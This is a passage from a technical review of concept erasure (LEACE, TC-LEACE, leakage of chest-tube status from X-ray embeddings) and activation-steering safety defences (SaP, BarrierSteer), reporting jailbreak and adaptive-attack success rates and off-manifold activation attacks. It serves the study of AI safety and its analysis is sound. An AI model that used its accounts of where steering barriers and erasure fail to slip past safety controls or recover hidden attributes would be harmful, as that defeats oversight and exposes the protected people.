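When the subgroups are equally common, the mean of x is 0 both with and without the concept. The concept is therefore guarded, and LEACE has nothing to remove. x is also statistically independent of the concept, so even a non-linear classifier could not predict the concept from x better than by guessing.

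If subgroup A grows to 80% of inputs, the mean of x becomes 0.8 × ½ − 0.2 × ½ = 0.3 with the concept and −0.3 without it, a difference of 0.6. A rule that predicts "present" whenever x is positive is then right 80% of the time, up from 50%. But x still takes only the values +½ and −½, both common before. A test that checks one activation at a time would therefore accept every input, because only the proportions of the subgroups have changed.

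The guarantee can also hold when every activation leaves the old support. If a change in the inputs adds the same vector to every activation, both means shift by that vector, and their difference after erasure is still zero. Checking whether activations stay inside a region is therefore not enough to determine whether the concept stays guarded.

Whether the guarantee holds also depends on the data used to fit the eraser. An eraser fitted at the 80/20 mix would remove the x axis, which would guard the concept at any mix. The problem doesn't appear in the balanced sample because the two subgroups cancel.

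If we add a second coordinate y, equal to +1 in subgroup A and −1 in subgroup B, and the subgroups are equal in size, a linear reader of both coordinates still learns nothing about the concept. But the product xy is +½ whenever the concept is present and −½ whenever it is absent, so a non-linear reader can recover the concept every time. The later layers of a neural network are non-linear, so linear guardedness at one layer does not prove that the network has stopped using the concept.

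Belrose and colleagues acknowledged this limit and conjectured that blocking every non-linear reader without damaging the activations is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Researchers have since built non-linear erasers and tested them against selected readers. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) used three extra kinds of probe to look for gender in erased representations of short biographies. The probes' accuracy was only 0.6 to 3.1 points above the 53.7% achieved by always guessing the majority gender, while accuracy at predicting profession stayed between 73% and 75%. These are good results, but another kind of probe could still detect gender more accurately. Even complete independence, which such erasers aim for, can disappear when the mix changes, as it did for x.

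### Leakage within subgroups

Guardedness over a whole population also allows differences within subgroups. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and compared how often a classifier recognised women's and men's professions correctly. The typical gap between women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased activations. The theorem allows such a gap because it guarantees equal average scores for women and men only across all professions combined.

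He and colleagues call this kind of residual information *conditional leakage* and measured it in a realistic setting. A hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but it wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Each embedding is the 768 numbers that an image network computes at its last layer. In their 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 39% of the images with pneumothorax also showed a tube, compared with about 1% of the others.

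They fitted LEACE on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third. The attackers were a logistic regression and a small neural network. Each attacker's score is the probability that it ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one, so 0.5 means guessing.

On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as it must. On new patients, the better attacker scored 0.804 without knowing the diagnosis, less than the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone. The embeddings still held information that the diagnosis did not. When attackers knew the diagnosis and had to rank images that shared it, the score was 0.771, down only modestly from 0.870 before erasure. Logistic regression alone still scored 0.606. An auditor who compared only 0.804 with 0.886 might wrongly conclude that the embeddings add nothing to the diagnosis.

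Some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that when tube and diagnosis are associated, no release that keeps a linear signal about the diagnosis can guard the tube both overall and within each diagnosis. The covariance between embedding and tube is the average covariance among images with the same diagnosis plus a part due to the association between tube and diagnosis. LEACE makes the sum zero. If the embeddings still carry a linear signal about the diagnosis, the second part is not zero, so the first must be nonzero to cancel it.

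Their own variant, TC-LEACE, removes the mean differences within each diagnosis but leaves the overall association in place. It preserves the permitted task much better than LEACE does. A linear detector of pneumothorax scored 0.907 on the original embeddings, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE did not hide the tube any better from the strongest attacker, which scored 0.767.

An earlier defence for medical embeddings subtracts the overall effect of the tube from every image that has one, including the part of that effect that comes from the diagnosis. This overcorrects among patients with the same diagnosis. For these patients, the neural-network attacker scored 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on unprotected embeddings, depending on the network that produced the embeddings.

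He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, using four image networks. Most pairs were only weakly associated, and non-linear attackers accounted for most of the leakage. Without knowing the second attribute, linear attackers scored 0.54 to 0.55 on average after LEACE, while neural-network attackers scored 0.86 to 0.90. Among images that shared the second attribute, the better attacker kept 91.5% to 97.3% of its original advantage over guessing.

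### Released data and other data

The main X-ray experiment applied the eraser only to new patients, which mixed two causes of leakage. The guarantee was imprecise on the new data, and it did not cover differences within a diagnosis. In a follow-up analysis, He and colleagues separated the two causes by fitting the erasers on the same embeddings that were to be released. The table gives the logistic-regression attacker's scores within each diagnosis.

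| Eraser | Fitted on | No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | other patients | 0.608 | 0.604 |
| LEACE | released embeddings | 0.564 | 0.530 |
| TC-LEACE | other patients | 0.651 | 0.594 |
| TC-LEACE | released embeddings | 0.502 | 0.483 |

After TC-LEACE was fitted on the released embeddings, the linear attacker did no better than chance, as TC-LEACE's theorem predicts. LEACE still leaked a little information within each diagnosis, even though its own guarantee held exactly. Neither theorem covers the neural-network attacker, which still scored 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

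The difference between the fitting conditions comes largely from sampling error. After the activations are rescaled to vary equally in every direction, the squared difference in means that remains in the population is roughly

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

where d is the number of dimensions, n the number of fitting examples and p the share that have the concept. The formula applies when the original difference is large compared with the sampling error, and its result then does not depend on how large that difference was. For these X-rays, d is 768, n is about 11,000 and p is about 0.07, so the result is close to 1. The means therefore still differ by about one standard deviation in some direction. An attacker has to estimate that direction from limited data, so real attacks do less well than this suggests. TC-LEACE needs enough examples within each diagnosis, and only about 100 of its fitting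 images showed a tube without pneumothorax, which probably explains its score of 0.651.

Language models have wider activations, so they need more data. For an evenly split concept and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 independent examples would leave a squared difference of about 1.6, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1.6 million examples. Belrose and colleagues fitted their part-of-speech erasers on about 4.2 million tokens, although neighbouring tokens are not independent examples.

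### Inputs from a changed population

The new patients in these experiments came from the same hospital as the old ones, so the results show how the guarantee weakens even without a deliberate shift. To test a shift directly, one would fit a linear eraser on one population and look for the concept in another, such as a hospital where tubes are common for a different reason. None of the erasure experiments above did this. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, studied a related problem by measuring accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup, which does not depend on how common each subgroup is. Separating the unwanted concept from task-relevant information before erasing it raised this accuracy by about 22 points on average, at comparable leakage. But this accuracy only measures how well the model still performs the task,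 and the erased concept could still become readable again when the mix of subgroups changes.

The evidence about distribution shift is better for a different way of intervening on concepts. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025) studies image classifiers that first predict concepts, such as "striped", and then predict a label from them. An expert can correct a wrong concept while the system is in use, which is called a *concept intervention*. The simplest models predict the label from the concepts alone. Others also use extra information about the image, because the list of concepts is often too short to determine the label.

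The extra information helps on familiar images but causes trouble on unfamiliar ones. One such model, CEM, classified 74.4% of bird photographs correctly using a quarter of the available concepts. Its accuracy was 24.1% when 5% of the pixels had random black and white specks. Correcting every concept did not raise accuracy back to the level for clean images, because the extra information remained and was still unlike anything in training. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*. The simplest models recovered as the corrections accumulated, since each correction replaces part of the internal representation with a fixed value.

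Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed MixCEM, a model that relies less on the extra information when its concept predictions are uncertain. After corrections on noisy images, it usually matched or beat an approximation of the best classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. The exceptions were one dataset with unreliable concept labels and a small part of another. Before any corrections, MixCEM was only a little better than CEM, at 29.7% on the same speckled bird images.

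These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show that a linear eraser would leak the concept under the same noise, but they do suggest a reason for caution. LEACE changes activations as little as possible, so almost everything in an unfamiliar activation reaches the next layer, including any trace of the concept along directions that carried none in the fitting data.

### Erasure as a tool for a known dataset

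A defender of linear erasure could object that this standard is too strict for the method. *LEACE* gives two purposes for erasure, fairness and interpretability, and both often involve a dataset the researcher already has. In those cases D is that dataset, so it cannot shift.

The reply works well for analysis. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain language models' predictions, includes LEACE as a way to estimate how much a concept matters. The benchmark compares a model's predictions before and after erasure on a fixed set of disease-detection examples, so the eraser doesn't need to work on other texts. Non-linear traces of a concept can still make the concept's effect look too small.

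A one-off release of embeddings is similar, because the hospital can fit the eraser on exactly the embeddings it will publish. It still has to decide whether hiding information about the tube on average across those embeddings is enough, and a recipient could still train a neural network to recover that information.

If a fairness tool is still in use, such as a classifier that screens job applicants, the guarantee covers only the applicants in the fitting data. Later applicants may come from other professions or regions, or from the same ones in different proportions. The operator can re-estimate the group means from recent applicants and refit the eraser if the means have drifted apart, but this requires knowing the protected attribute for a large enough sample.

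The reply fails when erasure must control a model's behaviour on prompts nobody has yet written. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common form of steering, which removes an activation's component along a concept direction, is a special case of LEACE when activations have zero mean and unit variance in every direction. The guarantees of optimality and zero covariance again hold on average over the distribution of activations. A user who repeats one unusual prompt replaces that distribution with a single point, and an average over the original prompts doesn't constrain the result there.

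## Guarantees that hold for a learned safe set

AlphaSteer's proof covers a subspace of harmless activations and does not establish what happens to harmful ones. Other methods learn a boundary between safe and unsafe activations from labelled examples, then correct any activation that lands on the unsafe side while the model runs. The assumed region is the safe side of this boundary, and the methods try to keep activations there. Their proofs therefore concern whether activations stay in that region, and do not establish that the model writes harmless text when they do.

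### A polytope of safe activations

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, introduced SaP (Safety Polytope), which uses linear constraints. It first converts the activation h at one layer into a list of features f(h), using a linear map that sets negative results to zero. An activation counts as safe if

φₖ · f(h) ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K.

Each constraint is one flat side of the polytope. During training, a safe example adds to the loss if it breaks any constraint or comes within a margin of doing so. An unsafe example adds to the loss unless it breaks its assigned constraint by at least that margin.

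The idea comes from work on decision problems with unknown constraints. If the true constraints are linear and two points satisfy them, so does every weighted average of the two. The convex hull of known safe points therefore lies inside the true safe set. That result concerns average features over whole sequences of decisions, and computing a hull in thousands of dimensions is infeasible, so Chen and colleagues train a classifier instead. The classifier's boundary runs between the safe and unsafe examples, and the region it treats as safe can include activations outside the hull, where the convexity argument doesn't guarantee safety. They acknowledge that SaP lacks a rigorous theory and that the known bounds on learning polytopes need assumptions that are hard to verify.

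When an activation breaks a constraint, SaP searches for the nearest activation that satisfies all the constraints, and the model continues from the result. In practice, the search takes a limited number of gradient steps and penalises violations without forbidding them, so the corrected activation may still be outside the polytope.

For each model, Chen and colleagues trained SaP on the three most effective attacks and tested it on nine. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B, with almost no change in MMLU accuracy. However, the steered Ministral model produced incoherent text under many attacks, which presumably also counts as a failed attack.

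An ordinary neural network trained to classify the same activations was more accurate than the polytope on all three models (97.3% against 91.2% on Llama2-7B), but it gave weaker protection when used for steering in the same way. One likely reason is that steering creates new activations, selected only because the network classifies them as safe, and it may be wrong about them even if it is accurate on the labelled activations.

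### Training the barriers

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer: LLM Safety via Learning Barrier Steering*, replaced the flat constraints with neural networks and the gradient search with a formula. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains K networks called barriers, each of which maps an activation to a single number bₖ(h). The safe set contains the activations for which bₖ(h) ≥ 0 for every k. The training loss is L_safe + λL_unsafe, where

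L_safe = the sum over safe examples h and barriers k of max(0, −bₖ(h)),

L_unsafe = the sum over unsafe examples h of max(0, minₖ bₖ(h) + ε).

The first term is zero when no barrier is negative on any safe example. The second is zero when every unsafe example has at least one barrier at −ε or below.

A separate classifier labels each whole response as harmful or harmless, and the activation at every token gets its response's label. The first few words of a harmful answer therefore count as unsafe even if a harmless answer starts with the same words. This produced about 2.75 million labelled activations per model, but they came from only 320 harmful behaviours, so they are far less varied than that many independent examples would be.

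### Correcting an activation

*Control barrier functions* come from control theory, where engineers use them to keep a robot or vehicle inside a safe region. Suppose that the state h moves with a velocity u that a controller can choose. The barrier b(h) then changes at the rate ∇b(h) · u, and the controller must satisfy

∇b(h) · u + αb(h) ≥ 0.

Inside the safe set, b is positive and may fall, but the allowed rate of decrease shrinks as b approaches zero. Outside the set, b is negative and must rise. Under standard regularity conditions, a state that starts inside the set never leaves if the condition holds at every moment. A larger α forces a state outside the set to return faster.

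BarrierSteer treats the activations at successive tokens, hₜ₋₁ and hₜ, as positions of a moving point. The model's own movement is u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. If any barrier is negative at hₜ, the method solves a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇bₖ(hₜ) · u + αbₖ(hₜ) ≥ 0 for every k.

It then replaces hₜ with h′ = hₜ₋₁ + u. With a single barrier, the solution is

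h′ = hₜ + max(0, −∇b · u₀ − αb) ∇b / ‖∇b‖²,

with b and ∇b taken at hₜ. The correction moves the activation in the direction that raises the barrier fastest.

A one-dimensional example shows how the correction depends on the previous activation. Let b(h) = h, so that negative activations are unsafe, and let α = 0.1. The current activation is −2 in each row below, so the condition requires u ≥ 0.2.

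| Previous activation | Current activation | Model's movement u₀ | Chosen u | Corrected activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| −1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| −5 | −2 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

When the previous activation is 1, the correction brings the new activation back into the safe set. When it is −1.5, the correction only brings the new activation closer to the set. When it is −5, the activation is already moving towards the boundary fast enough, so the method leaves the new activation at −2. In all three cases, the model generates its next token from the value in the last column. Tran and colleagues say that one step may not bring an activation into the safe set.

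### The combined barrier and Theorem 1

Solving the quadratic program for many barriers is slow, so BarrierSteer's default version first merges them into

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κbₖ(h)).

B is a smooth minimum of the barriers bₖ. It never exceeds the smallest bₖ, so B(h) ≥ 0 implies that every barrier is non-negative. It is also at most (ln K)/κ below the smallest bₖ, a gap of at most 0.014 in the main experiments, where K was 4 and κ was 100. With one merged barrier, the closed-form correction takes about 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP's full search.

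Theorem 1 establishes that the chosen u satisfies ∇B(h) · u + αB(h) ≥ 0, which follows immediately because the inequality is a constraint of the problem that u solves. It also establishes that, if activations move as the method assumes, an activation inside the combined safe set stays there. Under the same assumption, the violation −B(h) of an activation outside the set shrinks in one step to at most e^(−α) times its size. This reduces the violation by at least about 10% for α = 0.1 and about 1% for α = 0.01.

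The conclusion requires the condition to hold throughout the step, but BarrierSteer evaluates it once, at hₜ, and then takes a full step from hₜ₋₁. In the last row of the table above, the violation is 2 at the current activation and still 2 after the correction. The result is a reasonable approximation if consecutive activations are close together and the barrier is nearly linear between them. Tran and colleagues state that they assume this near a single step, and they do not claim that it describes a whole response.

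### Three assumptions behind a learned boundary

The claim that a model will not write harmful text follows from Theorem 1 only with three additional assumptions, none of which the theorem proves.

Theorem 1 does not establish that the boundary matches real harm, since it would hold equally well for barriers trained on randomly assigned labels. Chen and colleagues write that predictions inside their polytope "are therefore safe", but this follows only if the classifier is right. Tran and colleagues more cautiously describe their guarantee as conditional on the barriers capturing the intended safety property. They point out that later layers can still turn an activation on the safe side into unsafe text, and they state that BarrierSteer does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

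The guarantee also assumes that the local model of how activations change is adequate. BarrierSteer sets the activation's velocity equal to the control u rather than learning the dynamics from data. This is accurate for the edit itself, since the method can write any vector into the layer. But the next activation depends on which token the model samples and on what the earlier layers compute from the extended text, and the equation includes neither. BarrierSteer compensates by evaluating the barriers again at every token, which catches a new violation only if the barriers classify it as unsafe.

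The remaining assumption is that new activations resemble the labelled ones. A barrier returns a number for every activation, but the training loss does not constrain that number for activations unlike the training data. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, although they did not set out to test it. They trained a separate boundary for each of 14 categories of harm and found that two flat constraints were usually enough. They also tried cones, where an activation is unsafe if it lies inside a cone around a learned axis. On Qwen3.5-9B, both kinds of boundary classified about 97% of test examples correctly on average.

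The two shapes can still disagree elsewhere. Suppose a flat boundary marks every point with x > 1 as unsafe, while a second boundary marks every point inside a cone that starts at (1, 0) and opens 60° to either side of the x-axis. The point (3, 1) is unsafe under both. The point (2, 5) is unsafe under the flat boundary but safe under the cone, because it lies about 79° off the cone's axis. If all the labelled unsafe examples lie near the axis, the data do not determine which boundary classifies (2, 5) correctly. Uehara and colleagues tested only examples from the same dataset and left adversarial attacks to later work. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their own barriers may not cover the activations for a kind of harmful behaviour that is missing from the training data.

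### Familiar attacks and an adaptive attack

The main BarrierSteer experiment used HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and automated attacks. Tran and colleagues divided its 400 behaviours into 320 for training and 80 for testing. They applied the same nine attack types to both groups, including adversarial suffixes, human-written jailbreaks and plain requests, so these tests measure whether the barriers work on new harmful requests in familiar forms. They used a tenth, adaptive attack only in testing, which optimises its prompts against the model while the steering is active.

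| Model | Nine familiar types, no defence | Nine familiar types, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% (±23) |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% (±2.6) |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% (±0.9) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% (±1.8) |

The figures are attack success rates, and the ranges are standard deviations over repeated runs. BarrierSteer nearly eliminates the familiar attacks on all four models, so the barriers transfer to new requests. Against the adaptive attack, its results range from excellent on Llama2 to poor on Gemma, where the spread between runs is larger than the average improvement. The Llama2 result is less distinctive because adding safety reminders to the prompt reduced the adaptive attack's success to 2%. However, the reminders made the model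 refuse 68% of harmless requests, compared with 43% under BarrierSteer.

Tran and colleagues also report the steering strength inconsistently. They say that these results use α = 0.01, but the rows for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 match their separate results for α = 0.1. Only the Qwen2 row matches α = 0.01. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded against Gemma 73% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

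SaP did worse in this experiment than in its original evaluation on two of the three models that both studies tested. With SaP, attacks on Ministral succeeded 23.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% in the original evaluation. Attacks on Llama2 succeeded 6.9% of the time, slightly more than the 6.1% without a defence. Tran and colleagues attribute such differences to their stricter split, since some earlier evaluations included behaviours that also appeared in training. That would fit a boundary that transfers poorly to new requests. But SaP did better than before on Qwen2 (5.4% against 11.8%), and the two studies also used different attacks for training. The adaptive attack succeeded between 63% and 76% of the time against SaP, about as often as with no defence.

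Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the adaptive attack pushes activations outside the labelled region, so this is only one possible explanation for the gap between familiar and adaptive attacks. The attack's activations could equally lie among the labelled ones, on the wrong side of an inaccurate boundary. The barriers could also classify the activations as unsafe while the correction is too small, or the correction could succeed at layer 20 and later layers could still produce harmful text.

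On Gemma, the adaptive attack's success rate stayed between 53% and 73% at all seven steering strengths α from 0.001 to 1, with no downward trend. This suggests that the problem wasn't merely too small a correction, since increasing α should then have helped. The barriers may have given many of the attack's activations a positive value, in which case BarrierSteer wouldn't correct them at any strength. The correction may also have pointed in an unhelpful direction. Recording the barrier values during successful attacks would distinguish these two explanations, and comparing the activations with the labelled sample would show whether they differed from it.

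### The cost of stronger steering

On the other models, stronger steering reduced the adaptive attack's success, but often by damaging the model. The table shows the results for two of these models. The refusals are of harmless requests from XSTest, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Strength α | Adaptive attack success | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
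|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | none | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |
| Ministral-8B | none | 74.0% | 20.4% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.1 | 19.6% | 21.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.2 | 11.3% | 68.3% | 55.8% | 10.3% |

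At α = 0.1, Ministral became much safer with little loss. Doubling α made it refuse most harmless requests and fail most mathematics problems, although the refusal rate varied a great deal between runs. α would therefore need careful testing on each new model. Qwen2's mathematics accuracy halved even at the weakest setting, but SaP and two methods that steer along a fixed direction lowered it by about the same amount, so the barriers are probably not the cause.

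The same trade-off complicates a second experiment, in which Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers separately, one for each risk category in the WildGuardMix dataset. Merging them reduced Qwen2's rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with an average of 4.7% for a single barrier. They present this as evidence that separately trained barriers can work together. However, they used α = 1, the strength at which Qwen2 had refused 77% of harmless requests in the HarmBench experiment, and they did not report refusals for the merged barriers.

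Tran and colleagues also used κ = 0.01, which makes (ln K)/κ about 264, so B is negative unless at least one barrier exceeds 264. If the trained barriers never reach such values, the combined safe set is empty, and there are no activations that Theorem 1 guarantees will stay safe. In that case, the merged correction may work mainly because it is very strong. With κ = 50, 7.6% of answers were harmful. They suggest that a small κ helps by taking more categories into account at once, which may also be true.

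### Bounding the error of the local model

Control theorists have faced a similar problem with robots. A controller is easier to verify in a small latent space than in the full space of positions and speeds, but the guarantee then applies only to a simplified model of the robot. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the guarantee also holds for the real system.

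Let x be the real state, f(x) the next real state under the controller, and E an encoder that maps real states to latent ones. Let g be the latent model, which predicts the next latent state. Lutkus and colleagues require a number γ such that

‖E(f(x)) − g(E(x))‖ ≤ γ

for every x in a stated domain. In other words, encoding the real next state must give nearly the same result as predicting it in the latent space.

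They also derive the latent safe set from a set of safe real states that the engineer supplies. A latent state counts as safe only if no unsafe real state maps to it, so if the encoder cannot distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one, both count as unsafe. The latent safe set is therefore conservative by construction, whereas BarrierSteer estimates its safe set from labels.

Suppose that a barrier b in the latent space satisfies b(g(z)) ≥ (1 − α)b(z), with α between 0 and 1, and changes by at most L times the distance between two latent states. The real system then satisfies

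b(E(f(x))) ≥ (1 − α)b(E(x)) − Lγ.

If b(E(x)) is at least −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is also at least −Lγ/α, because (1 − α)(−Lγ/α) − Lγ = −Lγ/α. Therefore, if b starts at or above this level on the real system, it never falls below it. The system remains safe as long as every latent state with b ≥ −Lγ/α belongs to the latent safe set. Model error thus requires a safety margin of Lγ/α. With L = 1, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the margin is 0.5, ten times the model's one-step error.

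Lutkus and colleagues applied their theory to balancing a pole on a cart and avoiding a collision between two vehicles. Even for systems this small, the bound γ is hard to satisfy because it has to hold for every state in the domain. Training minimises the latent model's average error on sampled trajectories, which can be low even if the error is large at a state outside the sample.

BarrierSteer has no counterpart to γ. To obtain one, researchers would have to bound the difference between an activation's assumed motion and its actual motion after the model samples a token, and do so for every prompt they want to cover. They would also have to define the real safe set by specifying precisely which texts are harmful. For a pair of vehicles, an engineer can define the safe set by a minimum distance.

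## What the network does outside the region

The labels used to train a safety barrier do not determine its output for an unfamiliar activation, and much the same is true of the network as a whole. Training reduces errors on the training inputs but can leave the response to other inputs partly to chance. Researchers have found both badly wrong and ordinary responses to such inputs.

### Weights that training never changes

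Suppose the first layer of a network computes Wx, and let w be one row of W. A step of gradient descent changes w by

Δw = −η Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ,

where the xᵢ are the training inputs, η is the step size, and cᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to w · xᵢ. However complicated the later layers are, they affect only the numbers cᵢ. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs and lies in their span. If we split w into a part inside the span and a part w⊥ perpendicular to it, w⊥ keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. The training loss does not depend on w⊥, since w⊥ · x = 0 for every x in the span.

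For example, a linear model f(x) = w · x might have 10,000 input coordinates and training data that fill a 1,000-dimensional subspace. If the starting weights each have variance 1/10,000, then w⊥, the component of w orthogonal to that subspace, has a length of about 0.95. If the trained model outputs 1 for an input of length 100 in the subspace, a step of length 1.05 directly against w⊥, about 1% of the input's length, reduces the output to 0. A slightly longer step makes it negative.

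A step of the same length in a random direction perpendicular to the data typically changes the output by only about 0.01, because in 9,000 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w⊥. The model is therefore vulnerable outside its subspace mainly to someone who can search for the right direction.

### The theorem for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this argument to networks of the form

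N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x),

with m neurons, where the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. The output weights uᵢ are fixed at ±1/√m, and gradient descent trains only the wᵢ. The data have d coordinates and lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ perpendicular directions.

The first result is a lower bound on the part of the output's gradient that is perpendicular to the subspace. At any point of the subspace, this part has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights, where k is the number of neurons active at that point. If half the neurons are active and ℓ is 90% of d, the bound is about 0.47 for any d, while the length of typical inputs grows in proportion to √d.

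A large gradient does not prove that the predicted class will change, so they also constructed a perpendicular step z that changes it. Its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current prediction. The construction adds up the untrained parts of the opposing neurons' weights and subtracts those of the supporting neurons. In high dimensions these random parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a single vector can raise all the opposing neurons without raising the supporting ones. The same direction works for every input in a predicted class, and only the length of the step varies.

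The result holds only if ℓ is at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With d = 10,000 and ℓ = 9,000, the network can have at most 19 neurons. If a quarter of them count towards k′, the bound on the step is about 48 times the output, or roughly half the length of a typical input when the output is 1. The proof therefore guarantees a small step only when d is much larger than 10,000. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their technique, and they saw the same vulnerability in experiments with deeper networks.

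They also proved that smaller starting weights and weight decay reduce the perpendicular gradient. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), so the bound shrinks in proportion to β. A starting variance of 1/(2d²), instead of the usual 1/d, lowers the bound to 1/√d. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, multiplying the untrained part by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.0001, less than 1% of the untrained part remains after 50,000 steps.

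In experiments on three-layer networks, smaller starting weights made attacks perpendicular to the data subspace harder but had almost no effect on attacks within it. Controlling the untrained weights does not correct mistakes the network makes inside the region.

### Why the theorem does not carry over to language models

Language models violate most of the theorem's assumptions. All of their many layers learn, and training also changes the token embeddings that the first layer receives. The activations that reach a deeper layer shift as the earlier layers learn, so the deeper layer's updates lie in the span of all the activations it has received since training began. This span is probably the whole space, because even Llama's activations on harmless prompts vary slightly in every direction. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately, which can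 move an update out of the span. Developers usually apply weight decay as well. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to data on a curved manifold.

The simpler argument about w⊥ does apply to some safety components. Suppose an engineer freezes Llama-3.1-8B and uses plain gradient descent to train a small classifier on 1,000 of its activations. At least 3,096 directions are perpendicular to all of these activations, and along them the classifier's first-layer weights keep their random initial values unless weight decay shrinks them.

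### Leaving the region and going wrong

An input can be inside or outside the region, and the network can handle it well or badly. All four combinations occur in either *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) or later work on language models. Stutz and colleagues generated images by taking the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them within set limits. The data manifold is the set of images this process can produce, so it is known exactly, which is rare.

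A typical test letter that the classifier reads correctly lies inside the region. To find letters inside the region that the classifier misreads, Stutz and colleagues searched over the settings used to generate the images, such as the angle of rotation. Each result is a genuine letter that could have appeared in the test set. When they trained on more images, the test error and the search's success rate fell together. They concluded that these mistakes are ordinary generalisation errors.

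Ordinary adversarial examples, made by changing pixels freely within a small limit, were off the manifold and misclassified. For almost all of them, the nearest point on the manifold was the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Training on more images did not make the attack less successful. This fits the argument about untrained weights, because more letters from the same process give the network little information about directions that lead away from all of them. For handwritten characters, the researchers had to approximate the manifold from neighbouring images, but the attack again left it at nearly a right angle.

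Language models also make mistakes on inputs that look normal. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and paired each with six rewrites intended to preserve the task. Qwen3-32B gave a wrong answer to 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8%), and Gemma 4 31B to 185 of 2,568 (7%). The rewrites are readable English, so their activations probably lie in any region fitted to varied text, but confirming this would require measuring them.

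The size of the internal change did not determine which rewrites failed. On a separate set of reading questions, Hu and colleagues tried to repair Qwen's failures by moving one component's output toward its value on the original question. This restored the correct answer in 16 of 37 cases, while random changes of the same size restored none in 148 attempts. The failures also depended on the order of the answer options. Of 32 affected rewrites, 28 failed under only one of four orderings, and none failed under all four.

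A model can give a wrong answer even when its guarantee is correctly proved, because the guarantee covers one property and the answer can be wrong in another respect. For instance, if null-space steering adds exactly zero to an activation, the model gives the same answer it would have given without steering, even if that answer is wrong.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) gives an early example of language models producing wrong output when their activations are outside the region. Fort optimised changes to the vectors that a model computes for the first few tokens of its input, to force an exact continuation. Changing one token's vector could dictate up to about 100 subsequent tokens. In models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the length of the forced text grew in proportion to the number of vectors he controlled. An optimised vector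 will almost never match a real token's embedding, so the resulting activations lie outside the prompt-reachable set.

### Plateaus around real activations

The remaining case, an activation that is outside the region but harmless, is common in language models. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, replaced a model's activation after the first layer with points on the straight line between the activations of two unrelated prompts. Near each end, the model's output barely changed, but somewhere in between it switched abruptly from one prompt's output to the other's. The switch was sharper in larger models and after longer training, and it was absent in models with random weights.

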